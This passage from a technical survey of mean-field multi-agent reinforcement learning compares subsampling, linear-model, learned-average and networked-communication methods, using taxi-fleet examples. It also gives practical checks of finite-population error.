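The separate samples are a more serious problem. Suppose a taxi earns 1 whenever it is in the same district as the van, plus 0.01 whenever the van is in that taxi's favourite district. Half of the taxis prefer the north and half the south. The best plan is for everyone to meet in one district, and it hardly matters which. But the van and each taxi draw their own samples, and each sample happens to contain a small majority for one side, so only about half of the taxis end up with the van.

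The loss is 1/2 per step, and a larger sample doesn't help unless it includes everyone. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a million taxis and samples of 2,001, the total loss is 0.5, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.42. The theorem therefore can't hold in general for agents that act on separate samples. In this example, having the van announce where it is going is enough to fix the problem. Anand and colleagues also describe variants in which the agents share their randomness, which seems to be a necessary part of the method rather than a practical convenience.

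The experiments are small, but their results are more encouraging than the theory. With eight agents on a six-by-six grid, rewards rose steadily with $k$, and sampling fewer than eight agents gave only slightly lower rewards than using all eight. In a version of Gaussian squeeze with 8 and 50 agents, rewards also rose with $k$, and small samples saved a great deal of computing time. The theorem doesn't cover this second task, because the global state is the average local state, rounded up. The runs also used 20 simulated transitions per update, whereas the theorem requires more than $10^{40}$ when $k = 50$.

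### When agents can't communicate freely

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, avoid the mismatch between samples by letting each local agent see only its own state and the global agent's. The algorithm improves the global agent's policy while holding the local agents' shared policy fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until neither change helps much.

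The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which can be far from the best joint policy. Suppose all the taxis prefer the south and the bonus is 0.9. If the van and the taxis always go north, they earn 1 per step. If only the van switched to the south, the group would earn just 0.9, and if only the taxis switched, they would lose their reward for meeting the van. Neither side gains by switching alone, but they would earn 1.9 if they all went south.

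The algorithm accepts a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a tolerance, which the theorem sets in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of sampled agents. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three local states, two global actions and $k = 100$, the tolerance is about 262, but no value can exceed 10, so the algorithm would stop at once and return its random initial policy. The tolerance drops below 10 only at about $k = 79{,}000$, so anyone using the method has to choose a smaller tolerance and give up the guarantee.

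*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) extends sampling to agents that interact with some neighbours more than others. Each agent samples neighbours with probability proportional to how strongly they interact. If only 10 of the 999 other agents matter to a robot, a uniform sample of 20 contains 0.2 of them on average, while a weighted sample draws only from those 10. With $\kappa$ sampled neighbours, the gap to the best graphon mean-field policy is of order $1/\sqrt\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors. A guarantee against the best policy for the finite network needs a further bound, because this one compares only with a graphon policy.

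### Fitting a linear model

Bayraktar and Kara learn how costs and transition probabilities depend on the population's distribution $\mu$, then plan with the fitted model. For each pair of local state and action, they approximate the cost and the transition probabilities by weighted sums of chosen features $\phi_1(\mu),\dots,\phi_d(\mu)$. In the taxi town, a taxi's chance of arriving is $1 - m/2$, where $m$ is the central share. The features $1$ and $m$, with weights $1$ and $-1/2$, represent this probability exactly.

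In the coordinated scheme, a coordinator observes every agent in an infinite population, so at each distribution the population visits, it can determine the exact transition probabilities for every occupied state and every action the agents try there. It then computes the weights by least squares. For example, if the chance of arriving is 0.60 at $m = 0.80$ and 0.72 at $m = 0.56$, these two observations are enough to give the line.

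In the independent scheme, each agent observes only $\mu$ and its own states, actions and costs. After incurring cost $c$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ for the pair it has just visited:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\phi(\mu)\big[c - \phi(\mu)\cdot\theta\big].$$

It updates the transition model in the same way, using 1 for the next state that occurred and 0 for the others. This takes much longer, because each attempt shows only whether one taxi arrived, and estimating a probability of 0.6 takes many attempts. The scheme also works with finitely many agents, whose random fluctuations supply some of the variety in $\mu$ that an infinite population gets only from a shared signal. Agents that explore differently may learn different models, so they have to agree on one model and one policy before acting.

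A good average fit can still be poor at distributions that were rare in the data. If some linear model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the fitted one is accurate to within $\varepsilon(1+2\sqrt{d/v})$, where $d$ is the number of features and $v$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, which measures how varied the data are. With three features and $v = 0.01$, the error bound is about $36\varepsilon$.

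Let $\lambda$ be the largest error in the fitted costs and transition probabilities. If the agents observe the current distribution and follow the best mean-field policy for the fitted model, their loss in the original problem is at most

$$\lambda\,\frac{2(1+\gamma C-\gamma K)}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma K)} + M_N\,\frac{4\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

As before, $M_N$ is the sampling error in the distribution, here of order $1/\sqrt N$. $C$ is the largest cost plus the cost's Lipschitz constant. $K$ is the sum of the transitions' Lipschitz constant and a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent's next state can depend on its current state.

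Better features and more data reduce the first term, but only a larger population reduces the second. The theorem's benchmark is the best policy of any kind for $N$ agents, including one that gives each agent separate instructions, so the theorem is stronger than bounds that use only shared policies as the benchmark.

The bound requires $\gamma K < 1$. Bayraktar and Kara show why with an example in which each agent moves to state 0 with probability $\mu(0)^2$, where $\mu(0)$ is the share of agents already there. If all agents start in state 0, they stay there. If 99% start there, the share falls to 85% after four steps, 28% after seven and under 1% after nine. For $\gamma \ge 1/2$, the value is not Lipschitz continuous in the starting share.

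Their taxi experiment narrowly meets the condition. Each taxi is in a zone of high or low demand and decides whether to relocate. It receives a penalty of 7 for being in a low-demand zone and 1 for relocating, and every taxi receives a further penalty of $10(m-0.4)^2$, where $m$ is the share of taxis in high-demand zones. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the formulas give $\gamma K = 0.91$ and a finite-population term of about $980/\sqrt N$. Since no policy's total penalty can exceed 38.7, this term becomes informative at around 640 taxis. It falls below 1 at about 950,000 taxis.

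In the simulations, the loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A model fitted with polynomial and trigonometric features, which can represent the true model exactly, did as well as the true model. A model that divided the distributions into six bins added a small loss. The experiment measured losses against the infinite-population optimum, not the optimum for each $N$, but it is still a good template for testing a policy at several population sizes.

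### Learning which average to use

Hand-chosen features are difficult to find when agents have many states. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, learn them instead, assuming that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a short list of averages,

$$\bar f = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of states and actions and $f$ is unknown. In their routing game, an agent travels from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two layers of four junctions. There are 400 combinations of trip and route but only 56 roads, and the traffic on those roads determines every travel time. The 56 loads can therefore replace the 400 shares.

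As in deep sets, the order of encoding and averaging matters. If we average origins and junctions separately, we may learn only that half of the traffic starts at origin 1 and half passes through junction 1, so the road between them could carry anywhere from none to half of the traffic. A network that encodes each agent's whole route before averaging can preserve information about the load on every road.

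Current averages don't determine future ones. Two populations may put the same traffic on each road now but different traffic at the next step, so the action-value of a route can differ between them. The algorithm therefore evaluates policies along the whole predicted path of averages. It keeps every model that fits the records well and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case incentive to deviate.

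Suppose there are $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, each with a snapshot of $m$ other agents at every step. Up to constants, an agent can gain at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\kappa}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Theta|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right]$$

by deviating from the learned policy. Here $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate models, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\kappa$ measures how well the records cover an equilibrium and the deviations from it.

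The $1/\sqrt m$ term comes from observing only a sample of an infinite population, as in mean-field PPO. The theorem bounds the incentive to deviate in the infinite-population game, so we have to add a bound such as Yardim and colleagues' to cover a fleet of fifty.

The full algorithm is computationally intractable, so Makkar and colleagues tested only the learned averages, in a one-step version of the routing game. With 200,000 records and 1,024 agents per snapshot, the learned averages predicted rewards better than raw averages or a histogram of all 400 combinations, and led to policies closer to equilibrium. The histogram contains all the information but is noisy, and its network had to learn the roads from the data with the same number of parameters.

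### Learning from the agents themselves

The data can also come from the real population. Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, train $N$ agents in one continuous run, without resetting the population or calculating an infinite one. Rewards are computed from the empirical distribution, so the data include finite-population effects.

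Each agent has its own Q-network, which can take the population's distribution as an input. Most real agents cannot see the whole population, so they estimate the distribution from the states visible to them and improve the estimate by communicating with neighbours. They also pass on policies that have performed well. Benjamin and Abate prove that sharing policies this way can make learning faster than having one central learner update every agent's policy, and their experiments show the same.

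The work concentrates on coordination games, in which agents benefit from doing what others do and so have a reason to share policies. Training on real agents removes the need for an infinite-population simulator, but the target is still the equilibrium of the mean-field game, and the theorems compare learning speeds without bounding the loss at a given $N$.

The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Main assumptions | What the theorem covers | Main cost |
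|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, uniform sampling | Local agents interact only through a global agent | Loss against the best policy for $N$ agents, but not for separate samples in general | Q-table grows like $k^{|S_l||A_l|}$ |
| Anand and Karmarkar | The same, with less communication | Gain from deviating in the original problem | Samples grow like $k^{2|S_l|+4.5}$ |
| Anand and colleagues, weighted sampling | Known interaction strengths | Loss against the best graphon policy | Samples grow like $\kappa^{|S||A|}$ |
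| Bayraktar and Kara | Smooth, nearly linear model with $\gamma K < 1$ | Loss against the best policy for $N$ agents | Planning over all distributions |
| Makkar and colleagues | A few averages suffice and the records cover an equilibrium | Gain from deviating in an infinite population | Search over all models and policies |
| Benjamin and Abate | Agents communicate, mainly in coordination games | Relative speed of learning | One network per agent |

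Bayraktar and Kara give the most complete guarantee for an ordinary mean-field policy. Sampling is attractive when the other agents interact only through a central agent, provided that every agent acts on the same sample or knows the central agent's choice.

### Checking a given system

Anyone with a simulator of the finite population can measure the error directly, without knowing any Lipschitz constants. The first check is to run the mean-field policy with the actual number of agents and compare its average return with the prediction. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 runs give the average to within about 0.05, which is enough to detect the difference between 3.44 and 3.26 for the ten taxis.

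Comparing the learned policy with a few simple ones is also useful, because a policy can be poor even when its value is estimated accurately. In the earlier example with ten agents and two fast servers, sending everyone to the slow server beats the learned policy by 9.3. In a competitive problem, we can instead fix everyone else's policy and retrain one agent. Any gain that agent makes is a lower bound on the learned policy's exploitability, because training may miss the best deviation.

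Next, vary $N$. The way the error changes when the population becomes four times as large can indicate its cause:

| Error multiplied by | Example from earlier | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Taxi town | Small deviations nearly cancel |
| 0.50 | Imbalance penalty | The reward has a kink |
| 0.90 | Cooperative tipping game | Deviations grow over time |
| 1.00 | Taxis competing in pairs | The model ignores who interacts with whom |
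| 1.04 | Even-split bonus, from 100 to 400 agents | One agent can change the whole reward |

The rest of the simulation has to scale realistically. For example, if a larger fleet would still depend on ten breakdown trucks, the simulation should keep ten, and if each taxi competes with four neighbours, it should still compete with four as the fleet grows.

The third check is to compare predicted and realised distributions at every time step, as Yang did in the 2026 resource selection game. Some difference is unavoidable. If $N$ agents choose independently and a share $p_s$ should be in state $s$, the sum of absolute differences averages about

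$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{N}}.$$

For a hundred taxis with 40% in the centre, this is 0.08. A much larger difference suggests a shared shock, correlated movements among agents, or deviations that grow. The comparison has to use individual runs because averaging can hide the error. In the tipping game, half of the runs end with everyone on the left and half with everyone on the right, so the average over runs matches the predicted even split almost exactly.

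The final test is to change one agent's state or action and continue the simulation with the same random numbers, so that any difference in return comes from that change alone. In a problem that suits the mean-field approximation, the effect on the average reward shrinks like $1/N$ as the population grows. With the hospital bonus, the effect stays at 1. If exactly one of fifty taxis is waiting outside the hospital, a randomly chosen taxi will be that one only 2% of the time, so it is safer to test every agent in turn, starting from several situations that the policy reaches.
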